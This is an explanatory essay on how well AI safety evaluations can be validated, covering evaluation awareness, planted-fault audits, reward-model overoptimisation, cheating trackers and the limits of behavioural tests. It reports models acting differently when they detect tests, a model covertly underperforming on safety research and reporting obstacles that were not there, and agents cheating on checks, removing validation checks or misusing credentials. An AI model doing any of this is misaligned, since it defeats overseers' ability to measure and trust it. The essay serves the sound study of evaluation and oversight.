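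The conclusion rests on weaker evidence than a successful test would have provided. Besides benchmark scores from OpenAI, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The trend is a sensible starting point, but relying on it assumes that the model isn't a sudden leap, which is one thing an evaluation is supposed to check. The benchmark scores could reveal a leap, but they came from OpenAI, whose model was under review. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, but asks readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

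METR could probably have narrowed the range with more work. It believes that the prompts and the exact task wording affect how often a model cheats. Rerunning the long tasks with clearer rules and the loopholes closed would have replaced some of the missing results with real ones.

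## When a model recognises the test

Rerunning METR's tasks would help because some of the problems were in the tasks. Repeating a measurement doesn't help when the subject reacts to being measured. Many patients' blood pressure rises when a doctor takes it, and ten more readings in the same surgery would only give a more precise average of their raised blood pressure. Language models can react to tests too, because they often recognise that they are being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*.

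Suppose the model in the invented deception test conceals an obstacle in 6% of the jobs it believes are real, but in only 1% of the jobs it suspects are tests. If it suspects 80% of the staged jobs, testers will find a rate of 2% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6%), which is the figure the developer reported. Using 100,000 runs instead of 1,000 would narrow the range around that figure to 1.9–2.1%, but the model would still conceal an obstacle in 6% of real jobs that don't look staged.

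Testers can measure and correct a grader's fixed bias, but a model's reaction to a test depends on the model, the test and what the model takes the test to be about. A correction calculated for one model may therefore be wrong for a newer one.

Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting differently because of it are separate things. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares measures of how well 37 freely downloadable models detect tests, how much their behaviour changes and how far researchers can control the effect. Only one of the 15 correlations between these measures was statistically significant. A model that is good at spotting tests may not behave differently in them.

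### Recognising a test

The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study in which nine leading models judged whether 1,000 transcripts came from tests or real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools. Two human reviewers scored 0.996 on the agent transcripts. On ordinary chats, the best models scored 0.71 to 0.77 and the humans 0.81. The models also labelled transcripts as tests too often.

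The best model in Nayan and colleagues' study scored 0.714 at telling tests from real requests in chats, and 24 of the 37 models did better than chance. Many of them were probably reacting to the format. When the researchers used tests and real requests that both included the benchmark format, the best score fell to 0.622, and one of Google's Gemma models dropped from 0.676 to 0.508. Testers can fix this fairly easily by writing prompts that look less like exam questions.

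A test of an agent is harder to disguise than a replayed chat. GPT-5.2 classified OpenAI's simulated conversations as tests about as often as it did real ones. But OpenAI says that more capable models are better at noticing inconsistent responses from simulated tools, made-up data and obstacles that seem designed to test something, such as the missing file in the staged spreadsheet job. A setting that looked real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so testers have to keep checking it.

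### Mentioning the test

Testers usually measure awareness by counting remarks about testing in a model's written reasoning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this gives only a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

The gap between how often a model recognises a test and how often it says so can be large. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after each interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of tests in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone who counted only unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was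 less aware. The question itself may have made the models suspicious, so Opus 4.6 may have recognised fewer than 45.5% of the tests while they were under way.

A rise in a model's remarks about being tested is easier to interpret than a fall. According to OpenAI's system card, which thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. A decrease could have meant that the model recognised fewer tests or that it mentioned fewer of the ones it recognised.

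Researchers have to look inside a model to detect recognition that it doesn't mention in its output. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a signal in the internal activity of six open models that separated test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance. The signal was almost unrelated to what the models wrote, with correlations below 0.19. The models may have recognised many tests without saying so, or the signal may have mostly reflected the format of benchmark questions.

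Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of the open model Qwen3.5-27B to add a special symbol to its answer when it takes a prompt for a test, while rarely mentioning tests in words. The symbol appeared in 91% of answers to a general-knowledge exam and 8% of answers to ordinary users' messages. The researchers tried more than 30 ways of predicting the symbol from the model's internal activity, and none worked reliably. On a benchmark of harmful requests, the symbol never appeared unless extra instructions primed the model to use it, so the result is better evidence about exam questions than about safety tests.

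### Acting differently

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained two models to avoid covert actions such as lying and withholding information. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The training also made the models write more explicitly about being tested. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning and decreased when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore appear only in tests.

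Anthropic saw something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When its researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to suppress remarks about testing, the model sometimes became more likely to take misaligned actions.

Other models react less, or in the opposite direction. Donnelly and colleagues cite a study in which adding or removing remarks about testing had at most small effects on open models' answers. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that awareness of being tested changed how often models complied with harmful requests, but the size and direction of the change varied by model.

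The wording of a prompt can also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to testing. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models a set of harmful requests, and the models complied with 18.0% of them on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real. Perhaps any serious remark makes these models more cautious.

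The newest models may react more strongly to signs that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a staged task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. Claude Fable 5.2, the next version, went from 34% to 7%. The result comes from a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up, a test with obvious cues would be almost useless for estimating how often Fable 5.2 cheats in real use.

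### When models do worse in the test

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All six did so less often in the test, a result that OpenAI's December 2026 publication on measuring alignment also reports. Most people who worry about evaluation awareness expect the opposite, that models will behave better in tests than in real use.

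Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The models mentioned being tested in their reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

A model's guess about the purpose of the test seems to matter more than whether it recognised that it was being tested. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed the test was about resisting *prompt injection* (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads), it succeeded only 22.8% of the time. This makes sense because a model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction will probably ignore it.

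These guesses alone could make two equally careful models score differently. Suppose model A guesses the test's purpose correctly in 80% of runs and model B in 40%, and in the remaining runs both assume it is testing for prompt injection. At the success rates above, A would score about 54% and B about 38%, even if they behaved identically in real use.

The correlation between guesses and success could have another cause, such as confusing tasks that produce both wrong guesses and failures. To test this, Hsu and Arnesen varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose of the evaluation raised success substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a related pattern in another model, Qwen3-32B, which was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to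 comply with a request when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its safety.

The experiment is good evidence that a model's beliefs about a test's purpose affect its score. It is weaker evidence of how much of the gap those beliefs explain, because the test cases only approximately matched the real ones. Real warnings may be clearer than the ones testers write.

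Testers can't correct the scores by adding a fixed amount, because the gap between test and real use varied too much between models. Two models that both scored 50% on the test could respect warnings 60% and 87% of the time in real use. The test can still help compare models, as OpenAI found, but six models are too few to show how much.

### Counting the planted faults that auditors find

Developers also run broader alignment assessments, in which auditors search a model for any serious fault. OpenAI's auditor agents, for example, have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks and fabricating records without telling the user. But auditors can't count the faults they miss, so nobody knows what share of these models' faults the agents caught.

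Researchers get around this problem with *model organisms*, models they have deliberately given a known fault. If auditors who don't know the fault find it in seven out of ten such models, the assessment has a sensitivity of 70% for faults of that kind.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise of this sort that Anthropic's researchers ran in 2025, in which three of four teams found the fault. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and all four teams examined the same fault. In another 2025 exercise, auditors couldn't identify the models that underperformed on purpose just by exchanging messages with them.

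Human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer. AuditBench, which researchers from Anthropic and its fellowship programme helped to build, therefore uses an AI agent as the auditor. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted faults, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and lists ten guesses about its fault, and the audit succeeds if any guess is right. The agent audits each combination of model and tools 16 times.

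| | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only, all models | 35.5% |
| Chat and the most useful extra tool, all models | 58.0% |
| Average over all tools, easiest group of models | 51.3% |
| Average over all tools, hardest group of models | 22.2% |

These averages hide large differences between faults. Using only chat, the agent detected one fault, an excessive concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 audits. It detected one model's opposition to AI regulation in only one of 16 audits, but two of the extra tools each raised this to 15. The benchmark includes thousands of audits but only 14 faults, so it can't give a precise detection rate for a fault that isn't among them.

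Allowing ten guesses is also generous. An auditor who had seen the list of 14 faults could score 71% by naming the same ten every time. That auditor would wrongly accuse every healthy model, but every model in AuditBench has a planted fault, so the benchmark measures sensitivity and not the false-alarm rate.

### What a clean result is worth

A clean assessment lowers the probability that a model has a serious fault, and Bayes' theorem gives the size of the reduction:

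chance of a fault after a clean result = prior × (1 − sensitivity) / [prior × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − prior) × (1 − false-alarm rate)]

The *prior* is the probability of a fault before the assessment. Suppose it is 5%, and the assessment raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy models. With a sensitivity of 70%, the calculation is

0.05 × 0.3 / (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.9) = 0.015 / 0.87 = 1.7%

With a sensitivity of 20%, it is

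0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.895 = 4.5%

The first assessment reduces the risk by about two-thirds, and the second by about a tenth. AuditBench's detection rates mostly fall between these cases. The best tool's detection rate of 58.0% would lower the probability to 2.4%, and the 22.2% rate for the hardest models would lower it to 4.4%.

The false-alarm rate has little effect on the probability of a fault after a clean result. Cutting the rate from 10% to 1% would lower that probability from 1.7% to 1.6%. The prior matters more. If it is 50%, the probability of a fault is still 25% after a clean result from the more sensitive assessment and 47% after one from the less sensitive assessment.

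Evaluation awareness can make a sensitive assessment insensitive. Suppose auditors find a fault 70% of the time when the model doesn't recognise the assessment, but only 5% of the time when it does. If the model recognises three assessments in four, the overall sensitivity is about 21%.

Repeating the assessment helps only if the repeats can fail for different reasons. Five clean results from independent assessments, each with a sensitivity of 20%, would lower the probability of a fault from 5% to 2.8%. If the model recognises all five for the same reason and behaves well each time, the last four add no evidence and the probability stays at the 4.5% reached after the first.

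A clean test result can even increase the probability that a model is faulty. For example, if auditors flag only 2% of models with a certain fault, because those models behave so carefully in tests, but flag 10% of healthy models, a clean result raises the probability of that fault from 5% to 5.4%.

### How well developers know the sensitivity

In July 2026 Alexa Pan argued that the sensitivity of alignment assessments is poorly established. The published detection rates support this view, since they come from a few exercises with planted faults and range from about a fifth to well over half, depending on the tools and models. METR raised a similar concern in its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report.

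Developers have some reason to think their own assessments do better than AuditBench's agent. That agent runs on a small model from 2025 and stops after writing about 19,000 words, whereas a developer can use its strongest models, human experts and far more computing power. Sheshadri and colleagues also expect further work on the tools to improve the agent's results. Developers are trying to make tests harder to recognise too, but Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has warned that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

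OpenAI's main argument is that it combines tests with observations from training and internal use, controlled experiments, and auditor agents that keep adapting their attempts to provoke misbehaviour. This is a good argument to the extent that the methods fail for different reasons. A model that behaves well only in tests may visibly misbehave during months of ordinary work. But Anthropic also thinks that models may understand how people monitor them better than researchers assume, and that knowledge could help a model avoid detection both in tests and in ordinary work.

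A naturally occurring fault in GPT-6 Astra shows the strengths and weaknesses of combining methods. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's account of the discovery. When OpenAI's researchers asked the model for help with safety research, they noticed that it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. In most of these sessions, the company's automatic monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. OpenAI then tested the model on matched tasks. It met about 10% of the hidden criteria when the work was framed as safety research and 16% when it was framed as improving capabilities. One OpenAI researcher thinks the model may simply have found the tasks suspect and not wanted to refuse openly.

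An evaluator can also decline to give a verdict when a model's awareness of being tested is high enough. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator did this for a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. Declining was more informative than a clean result would have been, because the test's sensitivity was unknown.

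Developers can also rely less on the assessment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it isolates models from the internet during training and monitors them. These precautions reduce the damage from a fault the assessment misses, but they don't make a clean assessment stronger evidence.

### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

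A detection rate for planted faults helps judge a real assessment only if natural faults are about as hard to find. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their planted faults may be easier to find. They trained each model specifically to have its fault, and such narrow training tends to change a small, recognisable part of a model's internal activity. A fault that emerges gradually from ordinary training may be more diffuse.

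*Three types of model organism* instead describes some model organisms as worst cases, which researchers deliberately make hard in order to set an upper bound on a problem's difficulty. It counts AuditBench's models among them. On this view, auditors who can find faults in models that don't admit to them should have less trouble with a natural fault that nobody tried to hide.

Both views can be right about different faults. AuditBench's models are probably harder to audit than a model that openly displays a bad habit. But most of the experiments used Llama 3.3, a much weaker model than those developers now assess, and a model that is better at recognising tests and concealing what it does could be even harder to audit. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that the training method strongly affects how easily researchers can detect a planted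 fault from a model's internal activity. A high detection rate may therefore owe more to a training method that makes faults easy to detect than to a good assessment. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* argues that the field needs much better and more natural model organisms.

*Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the most badly designed training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The researchers did not choose the resulting pattern of behaviour in advance. The model, nicknamed "Hacker Opus", often cheated on graded tasks but did no worse than the ordinary version on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly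 visible, they could get it to do things it had otherwise refused to do.

Some faults show up when a model believes someone is grading it, whereas most testers worry about faults that show up when it believes no one is. A realistic test with no sign of a grader would probably miss the first kind, while an obviously artificial test might catch it. Making every test more realistic would therefore make some faults easier to detect and others harder. Testers who want to find both kinds should run the same tasks with and without signs of grading, and check that the comparison works on models deliberately trained to have each kind of fault (model organisms).

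## What validation cannot establish

Suppose the testers take all these precautions, and the rate of concealed obstacles in their staged deception test almost exactly matches the rate in an audit of real jobs. That is good evidence for the test, but the test could still be wrong, or could become wrong later.

### Errors that cancel

Two faults can add up to a match. Suppose a model conceals obstacles half as often in staged jobs as in real ones, and the grader wrongly flags 2% of honest reports. If the model conceals 4% of real obstacles, the test finds 2% genuine cases plus about 2% false flags, which makes 4%. With the same two faults, the test gives these results for three models:

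| Real rate | Genuine cases in the test | False flags | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| 4% | 2% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 12% | 6% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The test result is accurate for the middle model. However, the worst model conceals obstacles 30 times as often as the best one, but its test result is only 3.6 times as high.

Repairing the grader would improve the test, but it would also lower the middle model's result to 2% and so worsen the match with the audit. A developer who judged the test only by that match might well undo the repair.

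In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent's overall success rate with simulated customers was close to its rate with real people, partly because the simulation underestimated its success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

Errors that cancel in one setting seldom cancel in all of them, so testers can usually expose them by comparing the test with real use across several very different models. They can also check each source of error separately, as OpenAI did when it measured how changed traffic and poor simulation affected its forecasts. In the invented test, anyone who read the flagged reports would soon notice that half of them were honest. But testers can't rule out two errors that cancel in every condition they tried and stop cancelling in others.

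### Beyond the tested range

No number of ten-turn tests can distinguish two chatbots that behave differently only after turn 50. Suppose one has a 0.1% chance of giving a harmful reply at each turn, however long the conversation. The other behaves identically for 50 turns, after which its chance rises to 2% per turn. Both fail in about 1% of ten-turn conversations, but in 100-turn conversations the first fails about 10% of the time and the second about 65%.

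*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) explains that a model can pass a test with no failures and still cause harm constantly if the harm occurs only on requests that the test almost never includes but users send all the time. A clean result therefore puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in real use without a further assumption that links the test to that use.

Kaur also gives a reason to doubt that the assumption is harmless. Prompts in two popular benchmarks of harmful requests resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real queries from chatbot users. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the benchmarks imitate attackers and most of the queries came from ordinary users. Kaur acknowledges this but knows of no large public collection of real attacks to use instead.

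Evaluators can address this by running some of the tests at the edge of the range. Twenty conversations of 100 turns would distinguish the two chatbots, since the first should fail in about two of them and the second in 13. This is a much better use of money than another 10,000 short conversations.

Sometimes nobody can test the cases at the limit of a claim. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that testers can interact with existing models but must infer from them what future models will do. A developer can still limit how far it extrapolates, for example by releasing models in small steps and checking its forecasts at each one. Lin and colleagues recommend something similar for self-driving cars. They say that the claim should specify the roads and conditions that the data cover, and that anyone who extends it should provide new evidence.

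### When the proxy becomes the goal

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this happens with *reward models*, which score a language model's answers and serve as a proxy for human preferences in training.

Human judgements would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans, and its scores counted as the truth. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 comparisons between answers, and trained smaller reward models on most of them. These served as the proxies. A language model then wrote *n* answers to each prompt, and the proxy picked its favourite. As *n* grew, the true score of the chosen answers followed

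true score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here *d* measures how hard the selection pushes, α is the initial benefit of pushing and β is how quickly the benefit wears off. The true score peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and then falls. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, it goes like this:

| Answers to choose from | True score of the chosen answer |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 1.00 |
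| 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 |

The proxy's own score rises all the way down the table, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement.

Random noise in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall in the true score. If half the variation in the proxy's scores were normally distributed noise, the true score would rise half as fast as the proxy's, but it would keep rising. For it to fall, the selection must be favouring answers that the proxy misjudges in some systematic way. A good correlation on typical answers therefore offers little protection, because optimisation selects untypical ones.

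Gao and colleagues derived the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers and then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This 60-fold increase in answers raised *d* only from about 2.4 to 3.2. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score, and the ones they tried gave values that were too low at larger *d*.

Developers can limit the damage by stopping early. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth. They found that the safe amount of optimisation grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons behind the proxy, and that the achievable improvement grows with the square root of that logarithm. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would double the safe amount of optimisation but raise the achievable improvement by only about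 41%. So developers can calculate roughly when to stop, but postponing that point takes much more data. In both studies the "truth" was another model, and people may disagree with a proxy in messier ways.

AI agents can also optimise a score directly by cheating. The security startup Gray Swan runs a public tracker that includes 25 scenarios in which an agent can pass a check without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of cases, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Gray Swan wants rates very close to zero because agents have many chances to cheat each day. With 20 chances a day, an agent would cheat about once a week at that 0.8% rate.

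Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, measured the same tendency with other tasks. In one, the agent has to work out where a photograph was taken, and the image's metadata points to a file with the answer. Noticing the pointer is allowed, and opening the file counts as cheating. Three models appear both there and in the Gray Swan results that iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports:

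| | Gray Swan | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is far ahead on both tests, but the levels differ between them, and so does the ranking of the other two. The levels depend heavily on the tasks. When Phan and colleagues changed one sentence in a chess task, so that the agent had to show its ability against "other players" instead of the best chess programs, cheating fell sharply. They warn that a low score means only that the agent didn't take the opportunities they had planted.

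A cheating rate is a proxy, and developers can optimise it. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the tracker will start a race to the top. If developers respond by training on similar scenarios, the published rates will probably fall faster than cheating does elsewhere. Checking for this would require comparing the published rates with records of real work.

The best counterargument is that people can make proxies harder to exploit. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses coding agents to search benchmarks for loopholes. They audited ten benchmarks and, on four of them, cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly all to under 10%. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute reports that it also has people read transcripts before it publishes a capability result. That looks necessary,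 because every model in its analysis sometimes tried to cheat, and when asked afterwards, models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

### How long a validation lasts

A validation covers particular models, users and tasks, all of which change. Phan and colleagues found that older models such as GPT-5 cheated less than current ones on matched tasks, even when they found an opportunity to cheat. A tester who concluded in 2025 that cheating hardly affected a benchmark may have been right then but badly wrong now. The measurements can also change. Lin and colleagues note that California has expanded its reporting rules for self-driving cars, so comparisons between data from before and after the change have to account for what companies were reporting at the time.

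How often testers need to repeat a check depends on how fast the proxy and the target drift apart, and on how much error the claim can bear. If both grow steadily, and each one's growth rate is its number of doublings per month, then

months until expiry = log₂(tolerated error) ÷ (proxy's growth rate − target's growth rate)

Suppose a correction converts METR's time horizon into a horizon for real research at OpenAI, and an error of up to a factor of 1.5 is acceptable. METR's measure has recently doubled about every four months, while the 50% success horizon estimated from OpenAI's records doubled about every five. At those rates, the correction would stay within the acceptable error for about a year (log₂ 1.5 ÷ (1/4 − 1/5) = 11.7 months). At 80% success, the horizon estimated from OpenAI's records hardly grew. If METR's 80% horizon also doubles every four months, a correction for that success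 rate would last less than three months. These horizons are rough estimates, but they show that the same benchmark can need rechecking every year for one claim and every quarter for another.

A new model can also break the relation between a proxy and its target suddenly, which is harder to handle than steady drift. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, seemed to react far more strongly than its predecessor to being told that it was in a benchmark. AISI found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and suspects that the details of training matter more. If so, developers can't predict from capability alone which release will need a new check, and should run at least a small one on every release.

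Validation is seldom repeated for each new version of a model. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) describes adversarial testing as often episodic, meaning that a team finds serious weaknesses once and nobody tests later versions as hard. AISI adds that faster releases may not leave enough time for careful verification. Expensive studies can't keep up with releases, and the models in the largest biology trial were out of date before its results appeared.

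If only the model has changed, testers can reuse the grader's instructions and the sample of users' requests, and label a few hundred new outputs by hand. A method that has worked for several models in a row deserves some trust with the next one, but less than people tend to give it. Three successes in three releases are compatible with a method that works only 37% of the time, since such a method would succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

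### Outcomes that have never occurred

Nobody can compare a forecast of an AI-assisted pandemic with the record of AI-assisted pandemics, because there haven't been any. An analyst can only divide the claim into links and check the links. Here is an invented example for one year:

| Link | Best estimate |
|---|---|
| People who seriously try to cause an outbreak | 50 |
| Share who get past an AI model's safeguards | 10% |
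| Increase in each one's chance of success because of AI | 1 percentage point |
| Share of successes that lead to a global outbreak | 2% |

Multiplying these gives 0.001, or a chance of about 1 in 1,000 that AI causes such an outbreak that year.

Suppose each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, some will probably offset others. Errors in a product add up on a logarithmic scale, where independent errors combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so the total uncertainty is a factor of 2^√4, or 4. The chance lies between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 250. If all four estimates err the same way, the factor is 2⁴, or 16, and the range runs from 1 in 16,000 to about 1 in 60. For a correlation *r* between the errors,

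combined factor = 2^√(4 + 12r)

so even a correlation of 0.5 gives a factor of about 9.

When the same people estimate every link, their errors are quite likely to be in the same direction. For example, the forecasters in the Active Site study overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI and how many would succeed without it.

Checking one link reduces the total uncertainty only a little. If an excellent laboratory trial cut the uncertainty about AI's effect from a factor of 2 to 1.2, the combined factor for independent errors would fall only from 4 to about 3.4. The other three links would then account for nearly all of the uncertainty, and nobody can run a trial of the last one. The chain may also omit a route to disaster that nobody has thought of, which would make the total too low however well the analyst checked the links.

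Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, estimates how much valid signal remains in tests of AI agents. If the choice of tasks loses 30% of the signal, the simulated users lose 20% and the grader loses 25%, at most 42% remains (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). Caban calls this a heuristic and warns that it is too optimistic when models from one company choose the tasks, simulate the users and grade the results, because they share biases. The estimate is a useful warning against judging a test by its best part, but the 42% shouldn't be taken literally, since nobody has shown that validity multiplies like this.

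### Two analyses of what tests can prove

Kaur's main question is how far a test without any failures should change someone's mind. The calculation compares two possible models, one with a harm rate of *p* and a safer one with half that rate. After *n* clean results, the odds on the more harmful model shrink by a factor of

((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ

Suppose the odds start out even and the test has 520 prompts, like the popular benchmark AdvBench. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result lowers the probability that the model is the more harmful one from 50% to about 7%. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the probability falls only to 44%. To cut the odds tenfold, a tester would need 458 prompts in the first case and 4,602 in the second. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the lower is half that, even 100,000 prompts wouldn't halve the odds, and Kaur thinks developers should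 then say so and rely on other evidence.

The calculation is a good argument against the view that safety benchmarks are worthless, but it compares only two harm rates. Even the safer model, with a harm rate of 0.5%, would pass all 520 prompts just 7% of the time, so a clean result would be surprising for either model. The true rate may be much lower than both, or the model may have recognised the test, and the calculation provides no way to distinguish between these explanations.

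Kaur's more general version applies to skilled attackers as well as fixed prompts. It replaces the two harm rates with the chances that a testing campaign provokes harm from an unsafe model and from an acceptable one. If these are 90% and 10%, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. If they are 90% and 85%, five failed campaigns cut the odds less than eightfold, because the attackers would nearly always have succeeded against either model. An expert who tries 100 prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run only one campaign, so counting the prompts as separate trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

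Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, are more pessimistic. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and compared the model access needed to produce the required evidence with the access outside evaluators get. They call the difference the *audit gap*. Their central argument is that behavioural tests cannot prove claims of absence, such as "this model has no hidden objectives", because a model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. They call such claims *fragile*, but a fragile claim can still be true. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as a limit on bias or the presence of a capability.

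The two papers agree more than their tones suggest. In Kaur's terms, a model that hides its objective perfectly is no more likely to fail a test than a harmless one, so a pass doesn't change the odds of which one it is. Seth and Sankarapu point out that more frequent testing wouldn't change that.

How much this matters today depends on how well models hide misbehaviour from tests. Phan and colleagues found that agents which voiced suspicion that their honesty was being tested cheated no less than the others, so current models are evidently far from perfect at hiding it, and tests still catch a good deal. The argument will have more force if models get better at hiding. The inventory supports the argument less strongly than the logic does, because Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 documents against the original legal text and based the ratings of access partly on their own judgement.

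Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. Evaluators could train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and check whether disabling parts of the model changes its behaviour. They could also compare the model before and after safety training. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate. But researchers have to test a probe on answers they already know to be deceptive, so it may miss kinds of deception they haven't thought of. Seth and Sankarapu take this objection seriously, and if a pilot scheme can't make such evidence reliable, they want governments to demand narrower claims instead of accepting weaker proof.

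### Deciding without proof

People rarely need proof to make a decision. Kaur's rule is to release a model when the odds that it is unsafe are lower than the harm of an unnecessary delay divided by the harm of releasing an unsafe model. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay and the odds start out even, the evidence has to reduce the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean results when the harm rate in question is 1%, and 9,204 when it is 0.1%.

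A developer can also reduce the harm a mistaken release would do. If it releases the model to a few users first and can withdraw it quickly, a mistake might be only ten times as harmful as a delay. Then 458 clean results are enough at 1%, and 4,602 at 0.1%. Evidence that is too weak for a full release can therefore justify a limited one. This doesn't work for a model with downloadable weights, which nobody can withdraw.

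Even a 16-fold uncertainty may not change a decision. Suppose the outbreak in the invented chain would cost $1 trillion, and a safeguard would halve its probability. The safeguard is worth $500 million a year if that probability is 1 in 1,000 a year, and about $31 million if it is 1 in 16,000. If the safeguard costs $20 million a year, the developer should adopt it without waiting for better estimates. If it costs $100 million, the decision depends on whether the four errors are independent. With independent errors, the lowest plausible probability is 1 in 4,000, which makes the safeguard worth $125 million. If all four estimates are too high, the safeguard costs about three times what it is worth. At that price, it makes sense to pay for a second set of estimates from people who had no part in the first.
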